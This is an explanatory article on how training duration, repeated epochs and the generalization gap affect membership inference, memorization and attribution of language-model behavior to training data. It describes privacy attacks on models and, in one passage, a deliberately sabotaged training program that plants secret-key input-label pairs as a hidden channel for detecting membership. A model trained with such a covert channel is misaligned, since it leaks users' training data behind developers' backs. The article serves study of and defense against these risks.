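# How training duration and the generalization gap affect whether a model's behavior can be traced to its training data

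## What it means to trace a model's behavior to its training data

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its knowledge and habits come from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts a large body of text well. Tracing a model's behavior to its training data means finding the texts that caused something the model does, such as reciting a paragraph or giving dangerous advice. A publisher may want to learn whether a company trained a model on its books. A safety researcher may want to find the examples behind a harmful habit so that developers can remove them. Traceability is how reliably an investigator can find these texts, and it depends partly on how long training ran and how often each text appeared during training.

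### How training works

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Averaging over positions gives the loss in nats per token. A probability of one half for the correct token gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of about one in twenty gives a loss of 3 nats. Lowering the loss by 0.02 nats per token makes each token only about 2% more probable, but it makes a thousand-token text nearly 500 million times more probable.

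Training lowers the loss through many small corrections. The training program takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, write the step as

new parameters = old parameters − η × (sum of the loss gradients over the batch)

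where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Whatever an example does to a model, it does through steps like this one. Each use of an example in a step is an exposure, and a full pass over the training set is an epoch. Developers save copies of the parameters along the way. These copies, or checkpoints, let researchers see what changed between two points in training.

The generalization gap is the average loss on unseen data minus the average loss on the training data. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) gives the classical way of using it: error on new data equals error on training data plus the gap. The gap can become large. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained small models for 60 epochs on samples of web text. The models ended up predicting 44% of tokens correctly in text they had trained on and 28% in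 text they had not. (That is a gap in accuracy rather than loss, but the idea is the same.)

When a model makes only one pass over fresh text, it has not seen a batch before training on it, so its loss on the batch just before each step is a loss on unseen data. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) concludes that training on a stream of non-repeating examples directly optimizes error on new data.

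### The stages of training

Developers train modern language models in stages, and a behavior can come from any of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence for a family of models whose data and checkpoints the Allen Institute for AI has released in full. It begins with pretraining on a broad mix of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by mid-training on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering. A shorter stage then trains the model to handle long documents. Mid-training has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that blends specialized data with general text.

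Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good responses. In preference training, it trains on pairs of better and worse responses, often using direct preference optimization. In reinforcement learning, it generates responses, and a scoring procedure rewards the ones that succeed. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same order of stages for another open model, which has a public checkpoint from each stage.

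The training stages differ in size. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an earlier model from the same institute, against 34 billion for mid-training and 1.6 billion for all of post-training. Someone looking for the cause of a behavior in post-training has 1.7 million documents to search instead of 3 billion. In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of the text it trains on, so there may be no outside document to find.

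### Two meanings of "longer training"

A developer can train for longer by adding fresh tokens or by making more passes (epochs) over the same tokens. In the notation of Chai and Xiong's *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), a run of R epochs over U unique tokens processes D = R × U tokens. A run with D of 100 billion might use 100 billion tokens once, or 25 billion tokens four times. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classical scaling laws, which predict loss from model size and amount of training, contain only D, so they predict the same loss for both runs at a given model size. This does little harm when text is plentiful, but compute is growing faster than the supply of good text, and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes training for several epochs as already widespread.

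Repeated tokens at first reduce loss on unseen text almost as much as fresh ones do. Chai and Xiong found that a token in a second epoch is worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens falls to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs when the training budget is modest relative to model size, and after about ten at the largest budgets they tried. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that loss on unseen text started to rise again once models had made enough passes over the same corpus.

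Training twice on half of a dataset, instead of once on all of it, barely reduces predictive quality but can make training examples noticeably easier to identify. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained a small model of 44 million parameters both ways, using the same total number of tokens. They then measured how well an attacker could tell training examples from unseen ones, using AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the whole dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. The second pass may not explain the whole increase, because halving the dataset also left fewer examples competing for the same parameters. Longer training can mean adding new tokens, which adds steps unrelated to a given document, or making more passes, which trains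 the model on that document again. A claim that "longer training" helps or hurts traceability is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which is meant.

### Recall, influence and membership

Suppose the website of a small fictional island, Skerrow, has a page with two paragraphs. The first quotes a famous poem that thousands of other sites also carry. The second gives the time of the last Sunday ferry, 4:40, which appears nowhere else in the training data. The model is trained on the page once. For either paragraph, an investigator can ask whether the model can recite the text, whether the model's output would differ without it, and whether it was in the training set. These questions can have different answers for the same text.

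Reciting depends on verbatim memorization, which researchers usually test by giving the model the opening of a passage and checking whether it continues word for word. The model may well recite the poem but probably not the ferry paragraph. Neither result would show whether the page was in the training set, because the poem appears in many other places and models fail to reproduce most of what they train on.

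A model may reproduce a training text because the text is predictable rather than because the model memorized it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) notes that using reproduction as a test of memorization assumes the model could not have produced the passage without training on it, which is reasonable for long, complex strings and doubtful for short ones. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B to complete Wikipedia passages with the next ten tokens. It completed passages from outside its training data about 24% as often as passages from inside. They recommend using comparable texts that the model cannot have seen to set the threshold for any claim of memorization.

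Influence is a question about a different history: what would the model do if this example had been absent? Zhang and colleagues turn it into a definition. The counterfactual memorization of an example x is

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

They estimated it by training 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. The same comparison, applied to the models' performance on some other text instead of x, measures the influence of x on that text. On this definition, the Skerrow page has almost no influence on the model's recital of the poem, because the model would still learn the poem from the many other copies. The page might have a small influence on the model's answers about the ferry. Training a large model again without one example, known as leave-one-out retraining, takes far too much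 compute to do routinely, so researchers often rely on influence functions, which estimate the effect without retraining. Training data attribution means estimating which training examples caused an output in this sense. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) accordingly judge attribution methods by how well they predict what a model would do after training on a different subset of the data.

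Membership inference means determining only whether an example was in the training set. Carlini and colleagues describe it as a game in which a challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to show the other player a training example or a fresh one from the same source. The other player must work out which it is. A low loss is weak evidence of membership by itself, because some texts are easy to predict. The stronger approach is to check whether the model's loss on the example is lower than that of a reference model, a comparable model trained without the example. The correct answer for the Skerrow page is yes, regardless of how much of it the model can recite.

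Experiments confirm that membership inference and verbatim extraction can give different results. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports cases in which membership inference reached a score of 0.97 while the rate of verbatim extraction was zero. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a training example and how well their membership attack worked on it.

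### A source is not always a cause

Suppose a model answers that the last Sunday ferry leaves at 4:40, and a search finds a travel blog post that says the same. If the blogger wrote the post after training ended, it supports the answer but cannot have caused it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a supporting source a corroborative attribution and a training source that produced the output a contributive attribution. Provenance here means corroborative attribution, a document that states what the model said. Restricting the search to the training set excludes the blog post, but a training document can also state a fact without having done much to teach it to the model.

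Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared ordinary text search with a method that estimates influence from gradients, using each to look for the training sentences behind an 8-billion-parameter model's factual answers. Text search more often found a sentence that states the fact, with one in its top ten results for 77% of questions, compared with 50% for the influence method. To test each sentence's effect on the model, they trained it for one extra step on that sentence. Sentences from the influence method raised the probability of the right answer by 0.90 percentage points on average, compared with 0.41 for those from text search and 0.52 for sentences known to state the fact.

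The extra step gives indirect evidence about causes, because it shows what a sentence would do to the finished model, which may differ from what the sentence did during training. It does help explain some odd-looking results, such as a passage about a Dutch writer's birth in Amsterdam influencing the model when it was asked for his native language. The two kinds of source overlapped more in larger models and later in training, but they did not converge.

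Practical tools often search for provenance, though their names do not always make this clear. OLMoTrace finds word-for-word matches between a model's response and its full training data in a few seconds, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to read a match as a cause. *DataDignity*, by Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, uses the phrase "training data attribution" for ranking the documents that best support a response. Its benchmark includes decoy articles on the same topic with the crucial facts removed, so it can distinguish support from resemblance, but a document that supports a response did not necessarily influence it.

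### Scoring a test, for one document or for many

Most membership tests give each document a score, with higher scores meaning stronger evidence that it was in the training set. Say three members score 9, 6 and 4, and three non-members score 7, 3 and 2. The member has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs of a member and a non-member. The AUC is the chance that a random member outscores a random non-member, so here it is 7/9, or 0.78.

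An investigator who wants to accuse someone of using a document needs a threshold that rarely flags non-members. In this example, avoiding any false accusation requires a threshold above 7, and the test then catches only one member in three. With more data, the investigator can choose a threshold that wrongly flags, say, 1% of non-members and report the share of members it catches. This share is the true-positive rate at 1% false positives. Carlini and colleagues argue for this measure because averages can hide whether an attack reliably identifies any members. One simple attack on an image classifier guessed membership correctly 60% of the time, but caught no members when they allowed it only one false positive per thousand non-members. An attack that identifies one member in a thousand with certainty and guesses on the rest has an AUC barely above one half, but it is a serious privacy breach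 for the people it identifies.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two measures can diverge in a language model. The researchers repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, and inserted one document from each of several thousand matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. The official model, trained without those documents, served as the reference. For documents that were new to the model and inserted once, the AUC was 0.767, but the test caught 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If 200 of 100,000 candidate documents were members, the test at this threshold would flag about eight of them along with roughly a thousand non-members.

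The same evidence is much stronger for a collection than for a single document. An inserted document gained 0.0221 nats per token on average compared with its held-out partner, but the standard deviation across pairs was 0.0309, so any single pair is mostly noise. Averaging over n pairs reduces the noise by a factor of the square root of n. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting training on the collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. An investigator might be able to show that a developer used a publisher's archive without being able to identify any one article that was used.

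Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports that a small fraction of the training data accounts for most of the influence on a typical response, but that any particular sequence still has only a small effect.

Averaging over a larger collection does not remove the shift caused by training on similar texts. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, scientific papers that neither run had trained on also became more predictable, by 0.0421 nats per token, because the new run had trained on other papers like them. That is nearly twice the 0.0232 nats per token that a paper gained from its own inclusion. Without comparison texts from the same field, a test may detect only that the model trained on similar material.

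## How the generalization gap is tied to the traces of single examples

The generalization gap describes a model's average behavior on its whole training set, while an investigator usually wants to know about one document. Learning theory connects the two by showing that the expected gap equals the average rise in loss on a training example when someone replaces that example with a fresh one and retrains the model. A wide gap means that typical training examples leave a trace in the loss. A narrow gap is weaker evidence that they don't, because some examples may be exceptions to the average and because a trace can appear outside the average loss.

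### The gap as an average over examples

Draw n examples independently from one distribution and train a model on them. Pick one of the examples, z. Averaged over the choice of z and of the training set, the model's loss on z is simply the training loss. Now replace z with a fresh example from the same distribution and train a second model. The second model has never seen z, so its average loss on z is the loss on unseen data. Subtracting gives

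expected gap = average of (loss on z after replacing it − loss on z after training on it)

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, proved this for any training method that ignores the order of its examples. Theorists call a method stable if replacing one example changes its output only a little, so the identity makes the expected gap a measure of instability. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, use a version that also averages over the position of the replaced example, which they credit to Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*. This version also holds for methods that depend on order, so the average still equals the gap even if examples near the end of a run leave larger traces than examples near the start.

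The quantity inside the average is close to the counterfactual memorization that Zhang and colleagues estimated, except that it uses loss and replaces the example instead of removing it. This quantity measures what one copy of a text contributes, so a text that a model reproduces perfectly, such as the poem on the Skerrow page, can add almost nothing to the gap.

The identity assumes that examples are independent and that the test set comes from the same distribution as the training set. Training on web text fits neither assumption well, because sites copy one another and developers change the mix of data between training stages. If the test text is harder than the training text for reasons unrelated to training, the measured gap includes that difference too.

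### A worked example: estimating a mean

Suppose each example is a list of d numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1 and its own unknown mean. The model is a guess w at the d means, and its loss on an example z is half the squared distance between them, ½‖w − z‖². The average of the n training examples minimizes the training loss.

The average loss on an unseen example is ½d(1 + 1/n), where the 1/n comes from the error in the estimated means. The average loss on a training example is ½d(1 − 1/n), because each example has pulled the estimated means slightly toward itself. The gap is the difference, d/n. Replacing a training example makes it unseen, so the average loss on it rises by the same d/n, as the identity requires.

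Now suppose an investigator knows the true mean μ and wants to tell whether a candidate z was in the training set. A good score is how much lower the loss on z is under w than under μ, which here plays the part of a reference model. Apart from a constant, this score equals (z − μ)·(w − μ), which is large when the error in the estimate points toward the candidate. For a fresh example the product averages zero, with a standard deviation of √(d/n). For a training example it averages d/n, with nearly the same standard deviation. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

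(d/n) ÷ √(d/n) = √(d/n)

When d is large, the scores roughly follow a bell curve, and the AUC is Φ(√(d/n)/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table gives values of this AUC for 1,000 examples.

| | d = 100 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, d/n | 0.1 | 10 |
| Average loss on training examples | 49.95 | 4,995 |
| Average loss on unseen examples | 50.05 | 5,005 |
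| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.32 | 3.16 |
| AUC, using the true mean as reference | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 2% | 80% |
| AUC, using the loss under w alone | 0.504 | 0.54 |

The gap is about 0.2% of the loss in both cases, yet tracing is barely better than guessing in one and nearly perfect in the other, so the gap's size relative to the loss is a poor guide to traceability. Traceability depends on the gap's size relative to the noise that remains after the investigator adjusts for how unusual the example is. Without a reference, the variation in how unusual examples are is much larger than the signal, and the loss alone gives an AUC of only 0.54 even at d = 10,000.

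### The same gap from influence functions

Influence functions give an approximate version of the identity for models with many parameters. Near a minimum of the training loss, removing example i shifts the parameters by about H⁻¹gᵢ/n. Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on that example, and H is the curvature of the average loss, meaning its matrix of second derivatives. The loss on the example then rises by about gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ/n, which is its self-influence. The fresh example that takes its place shifts the parameters as well, but in a direction unrelated to gᵢ, so on average it adds nothing. Averaging over all examples gives

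expected gap ≈ trace(H⁻¹C)/n

where C is the covariance matrix of the gradients and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the mean-estimation example H and C are both the identity matrix, the trace is d, and the formula returns d/n.

According to the formula, traces are large in directions where gradients differ a lot between examples (large C) and the loss is nearly flat (small H), because there one example can move the parameters a long way before the other examples pull them back.

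If the loss is a negative log probability and the model can represent the true distribution exactly, H and C are equal at the true parameters, so the trace equals the number of parameters. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, with 32 billion parameters and 4,575 billion pretraining tokens, this would mean a gap of 0.007 nats per token, or about 10 nats over a document of average length. These figures only illustrate how a tiny gap per token can add up over a document, because the formula assumes the model is at a minimum with curvature in every direction, and a large network is unlikely to meet that condition after one pass over web text.

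### An attack that needs only a gap

Yeom and colleagues turned the gap into a guarantee for an attacker. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and some bound B. The attacker looks up the model's loss on a candidate and answers "not a member" with probability loss/B. Their measure of success, membership advantage, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. They prove that

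membership advantage = gap / B

In the proof, the attacker answers "not a member" with average probability (test loss)/B for non-members and (training loss)/B for members. Its advantage is the difference, (test loss − training loss)/B.

If a classifier's loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, B is 1. A classifier with 100% accuracy on its training data and 80% on new data gives the attacker an advantage of 0.2, which means the attacker answers correctly 60% of the time. The small language models that Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 epochs had an accuracy gap of 16 percentage points, so the same attack on them would have an advantage of 0.16 from looking at one token.

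This is a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. The attack uses no reference model, and in the mean-estimation example, adding a reference raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.99. The theorem also requires a bounded loss. Negative log probability is unbounded, so a gap in nats per token does not convert directly into an advantage.

Yeom and colleagues also consider a model whose errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a wider spread on new data than on training data. An attacker who knows both spreads has an advantage that depends only on their ratio. If errors on new data are typically twice as large, the formula gives an advantage of about 0.32.

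### How a bound on the gap grows with training

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, bounded the generalization gap in terms of the number of gradient steps. They compare two training runs that start from the same parameters and use examples in the same order, on datasets that differ in a single example. The runs stay identical until that example comes up. A step on it can push the two sets of parameters apart by at most 2αL, where α is the step size and L is the maximum length of a gradient. Whether the separation then grows depends on the shape of the loss.

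The simplest case is a convex loss, which has the shape of a bowl, possibly with flat parts. Hardt and colleagues also assume that the gradient changes at a rate of at most β as the parameters move, and that no step is larger than 2/β. Under these conditions a step on a shared example never pushes the runs further apart, and

gap ≤ (2L²/n) × (sum of the step sizes)

The sum of the step sizes divided by n is the number of passes times the average step size. For convex problems, the two meanings of "longer training" therefore affect the bound differently. At the same average step size, doubling the passes doubles the bound, while doubling the fresh data and still making one pass leaves it unchanged.

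If the loss also curves upward everywhere at a rate of at least γ, steps on shared examples pull the runs back together. When the parameters are kept inside a fixed region, the bound becomes 2L²/(γn), however long training lasts. Mean estimation meets the curvature condition with γ = 1. With bell-curve data, the gradient has no strict maximum, but its squared size is typically about d. Substituting d for L² gives 2d/n, twice the true gap.

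In mean estimation, one pass produces the whole generalization gap, and further passes would not widen it. With step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a single pass ends exactly at the average of the examples. There is no gap when the loss on each example is measured just before its step, but by the end of the pass the model's loss is d/n lower on the training examples than on new ones.

Neural networks do not have convex losses, and a step on a shared example can widen the separation by a factor of up to 1 + αβ. Hardt and colleagues deal with this by assuming a loss between 0 and 1 and a step size of at most c/t at step t, for some constant c. In a large dataset the differing example probably first appears late, when the steps are already small. After T steps the bound is, apart from constants,

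gap ≲ T^(βc/(βc+1)) / n

With βc = 1, the bound grows as the square root of T, so four times as many passes over the same data would double it. With a large βc, the bound grows almost in proportion to T.

These results are upper bounds, so they do not show that longer training must widen the gap. The non-convex bound is also of little practical use for language models. Developers usually keep the learning rate well above a c/t schedule for much of training, and β for a large network may be far too big for the bound to be informative. The bounds have an advantage over the gap itself because they hold for the worst case. If they are small, no single example can have a large effect on the expected loss anywhere.

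### How a small gap can hide traceable examples

If a model is trained on a million documents, it could be that replacing any one of 999,000 of them has no effect on the model's loss on that document, while replacing any one of the other 1,000 raises the loss on it by one nat per token. The generalization gap would be only 0.001 nats per token, but an investigator with a good reference model could still identify most of the 1,000.

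Yeom and colleagues prove that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for membership inference. To show that it is not necessary, they construct a training program designed to help the attacker. The program uses a secret key to turn each training example into a meaningless-looking input with an arbitrary label, and trains the model on these pairs too. Anyone with the key can convert a candidate into its secret input and check whether the model gives the matching label. Ordinary test examples almost never coincide with a secret input, so the generalization gap hardly changes while the attacker's advantage comes close to 1. They built this into image classifiers with very little loss of accuracy. This deliberate sabotage would not occur in honest training, but it rules out any general theorem that a small gap makes a model safe from membership inference.

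The mean-estimation example requires no sabotage. Suppose gradient descent starts from a known guess and stops after covering a tenth of the distance to the average. The gap falls to a tenth of its former size, from 10 to 1 when d is 10,000 and n is 1,000. Because stopping early shrinks the trace without adding noise, an investigator who knows the starting point and the stopping rule can still calculate the average from the result and run the same test as before, with the same AUC of 0.99.

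The gap can even be negative. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) study a linear regression problem in which every good predictor built from the training examples fits those examples badly. They call this benign misfitting. Each input has one strong informative direction and many weaker, irrelevant ones that together make up most of the input. To give the informative direction its proper weight, training has to take a step so large that the prediction overshoots on the training example itself.

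Suppose a model is trained on one example, drawn from data with variance 100 in the informative direction and variance 1 in each of 1,000 irrelevant directions. By their formulas, the best single gradient step gives a squared error of 0.09 on new data and 81 on the training example, where the label is 1 and the model predicts 10. Always predicting zero would give a squared error of 1 on both.

A membership test that looks for unusually low loss would misclassify this example, even though its very large error shows that it was in the training set. In a more varied dataset, examples whose loss rose could cancel out examples whose loss fell, so the gap could be near zero even though many examples left traces. The training and test inputs in this problem come from different distributions, so the stability identity does not strictly apply, but Ranade and Sahai cite a companion paper in which the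 effect persists with a single distribution. Their proof that misfitting is unavoidable covers linear predictors, and they show that a nonlinear method can prevent it. The result is a reason to look for both unusually high and unusually low loss, but it is not evidence that language models behave this way.

### Why rare examples leave large traces

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains which examples are likely to leave the largest traces, and why a developer cannot remove those traces without losing accuracy. He studies classifiers and, like Zhang and colleagues, compares training with and without an example. He measures memorization as the amount by which including the example raises the probability that the model gives it its training label. Average memorization equals the gap in error rate, apart from the small difference between training on n examples and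 on n − 1.

His argument treats data as a mixture of many small groups, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. In a long-tailed distribution, a large share of the data comes from groups that are individually rare, so many groups appear in the training set exactly once. Some of these examples come from groups with a frequency of around 1/n. Learning their labels improves accuracy because these groups will probably appear again in new data. Other examples come from groups so rare that learning them is useless. The training method cannot distinguish the two kinds from a single example, so the best policy is to memorize both.

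The effect can be large. Feldman takes 50,000 training examples from 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, where the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their group. With ten classes, even the best possible method has an error rate of about 15%, and a method that fails to fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. Limiting memorization also reduces accuracy more for small groups. In another of his examples, capping memorization at one half lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for a group with 50,000 examples and by 3.5 points for one with 10,000.

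A model that memorizes useful rare examples also memorizes mislabeled ones. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, notes that the two are statistically indistinguishable during training. An investigator who ranks examples by self-influence should therefore expect errors and oddities near the top, alongside useful examples of rare groups.

In Feldman's long-tailed setting, a near-optimal classifier has to memorize a constant fraction of its labels, so its gap is large. His theorem therefore does not support the idea that a good model can have a small gap and a few hidden traces. His argument does add that the traces are uneven, with the ferry time on the Skerrow page more exposed than the poem. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks, using influence functions to measure memorization. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization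 and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts that study as support, but describes it as unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets.

### When accurate learning forces traceability

Feldman's theorem concerns labels. A separate line of theory asks whether an accurate learner must let someone identify its training examples. In *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025) call a learner (ξ, m)-traceable if there are a data distribution, a scoring rule and a threshold for which

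- the rule flags a fresh example with probability at most ξ, and
- it flags at least m of the n training examples on average.

The ratio m/n is the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of ξ. With 1,000 examples and ξ = 1%, the sample mean is traceable with m of about 800 when d is 10,000 and m of about 22 when d is 100.

Their main theorem concerns stochastic convex optimization, in which a learner chooses d parameters from a bounded region to minimize a convex loss of limited steepness. A learner has excess error α if its expected loss is within α of the best possible, whatever distribution the data comes from. In the ordinary Euclidean version, suppose that α lies, up to constants, between

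1/√n and √d / (n√log(1/ξ))

Then there is a problem for which every learner with excess error α is traceable, with m at least a constant times 1/α². The hardest problems of this type need about 1/α² examples to reach an excess error of α. So if a learner trains on only about that many examples, a constant fraction of them must be traceable.

The range for α is empty unless d is larger than about n·log(1/ξ), so the theorem applies only to problems with more dimensions than examples. At larger errors, however, differentially private learners can succeed without exposing any examples. These learners limit how much any one example can affect the result.

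An accurate learner must leave a trace of its training examples because they are its only source of information about the distribution. An accurate answer must correlate with the truth, so it must also correlate with the examples. Each coordinate carries a little of this correlation, and with enough coordinates the total becomes detectable above the noise. Voitovych and colleagues show that, for the broad class of scoring rules they analyze, the average score of a training example, measured in units of noise, is at most a constant times √(d/n). The sample mean reaches that limit.

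They build on two earlier tracing theorems. By their account, Dwork, Smith and colleagues showed in 2015 that any method for estimating a mean is traceable once it is more accurate than private methods can be, and Attias and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 for convex optimization in Euclidean space. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) turns a test that recognizes training examples into an attack that recovers them. The attacker designs the data distribution, lists every possible example and runs the test on each. To keep false alarms out of the result, the test needs a false-positive rate of around δ²/n², where δ is the acceptable chance of failure and n is the number of training examples. With 1,000 training examples and δ = 1%, that is about one in ten billion, far stricter than the 1% that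 researchers often report.

Classification can work differently, because a learner may expose only a few of its training examples. Voitovych and colleagues consider classes of yes-or-no rules with a limited VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. They show that each class has a learner that needs as few examples as any other, yet is traceable on at most about (VC dimension) × log²(n) of its n training examples when the false-positive rate is very low. For cutoffs on a line, the number is a constant, however large the training set. A learner can place the cutoff using only the examples nearest to it, so the result reveals nothing about the rest. Such cutoffs cannot in general be learned privately, so a learner can fail to be private and still expose very few examples.

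This is consistent with Feldman. In his setting each group can have any label, so with 50,000 groups the VC dimension is also 50,000, and the limit on traceable examples is larger than the training set. Few examples are traceable when a simple rule explains the data, but many may be when the data is mostly separate facts, and text contains both kinds of data.

Neither theorem determines how traceable a neural network is. The convex theorem shows that a hard problem exists, but it assumes that the learner must succeed on every distribution and that the investigator knows the distribution exactly. Networks have non-convex losses, and a developer needs a model to work only on the kind of data people produce. The classification theorem shows that some learner leaves little trace of its examples, but gradient descent on a large network need not behave like that learner. The number of parameters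 is also not a safe substitute for d, since the data may tightly constrain some directions in parameter space and barely constrain others.

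## How repeated passes over data widen the gap and produce verbatim recall

When a language model is trained for several passes on the same text, its loss on that text keeps falling. Its loss on unseen text falls more slowly, then levels off and eventually rises. The generalization gap therefore widens with each pass, and after enough passes the model can reproduce some of the text word for word.

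### How the gap opens

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained an 85-million-parameter model on samples of web text ranging from 10 to 100 million tokens. Each run processed about a billion tokens, or about a hundred passes (epochs) over the smallest sample. Training loss fell throughout, but validation loss, the loss on held-out text from the same source, was lowest after 9 to 14 epochs. On 100 million tokens, the number of epochs that gave the lowest validation loss fell from 21 to 6 as the models grew from 11 million to 680 million parameters.

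When validation loss is at its lowest, it is momentarily flat while training loss is still falling, so the gap between them is already widening. A developer who stops training there gets the best model the run can produce, but that model still carries traces of its training text.

Model size affects the gap even when the number of passes is the same. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, which used 200 million tokens of web text, larger models had lower training loss and higher validation loss than smaller ones after four epochs. The best number of epochs depends on the training recipe. That study tuned the learning rate and the weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters) for each setting, and the best number of epochs rose with the amount of text. Yang and colleagues used a constant learning rate and no weight decay, and the best number fell from 14 to 9 as the sample grew tenfold.

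*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* gives a formula for the cost of repetition. Take a model with N parameters that makes R passes over U unique tokens. In the simplest version, its loss on unseen text is the loss that R × U fresh tokens would have given, plus a penalty of

P × (R − 1) × N/U

where P is a constant estimated from the training runs. In the version that fits best, each extra pass does more damage than the one before. The penalty covers only the harm to predictions on unseen text. Repetition also pushes training loss below what fresh text would give, so the gap is probably wider than the penalty.

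For one compute budget and 500 million unique tokens, the best model under the classical scaling law had 700 million parameters and was trained for ten epochs, while the best under the new formula had 2.2 billion parameters and was trained for three. The larger model's loss on unseen text was 0.14 nats per token lower. It is unclear which model's behavior would be easier to trace to its training data, because the larger one is trained on each document fewer times but probably learns more from it each time.

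### Repetition within a larger mix of text

Developers often repeat only a small, valuable part of their data. Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, a paper from the company DatologyAI, mixed a specialized dataset of 300 million tokens into the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens. When music notation made up 5% of the mix, the model passed over it about 33 times. They measured the gap on the specialized text directly and found that it followed

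gap = A × T^b

where T is the number of training tokens so far, and A and b depend on the specialized share of the mix. For shares of up to 10%, b was positive but below 1, so the gap kept growing at a slowing rate. They model b as a weighted average of a positive number for the specialized text and a negative one for the general text. On this account, fresh general text holds the gap back.

The model could repeat the specialized data many more times before overfitting when that data was mixed with other text. When it trained on the specialized data alone, its loss on unseen specialized text began to rise after about 5 passes. With music notation as 10% of the mix, the rise began after 50 to 70 billion tokens, or roughly 17 to 23 passes. The number of times a model trained on a document is therefore not enough to predict how large a trace the document left.

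Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, kept repeated documents at 10% of the training tokens and varied how many times each one appeared. Loss on unseen text was worst at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case, about 155 repeats of a 4.5-million-token pool, wasted about a third of the compute. They attribute this to a trade-off between fitting the repeated documents and predicting everything else. Memorizing a large pool brings little benefit when it is repeated only a few times, while the model can memorize a tiny pool with little effect on its other predictions. If so, near-normal loss on unseen text could accompany either almost no memorization or thorough memorization of a small pool.

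### One pass over fresh text

With a single pass, the average gap stays small. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) scored finished models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters on their own training batches, in the order they were used in training. The models did about as well on early batches as on unseen text. Their loss was lower on some later batches, but this dip became shallower as the number of training tokens per parameter increased. This agrees with the formula trace(H⁻¹C)/n, in which the gap shrinks as the number of fresh examples n grows.

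Repetition adds exposures to each text and moves the last one closer to the end of training. In a single-pass run, the average text last appears halfway through, while in a ten-epoch run every text last appears within the final tenth.

### Testing for verbatim recall

The standard extraction test gives the model the first k tokens of a training sequence and lets it generate greedily, always picking the most probable next token. The sequence counts as extractable if the output exactly matches the sequence's actual continuation. The opening and the continuation are commonly 32 tokens each.

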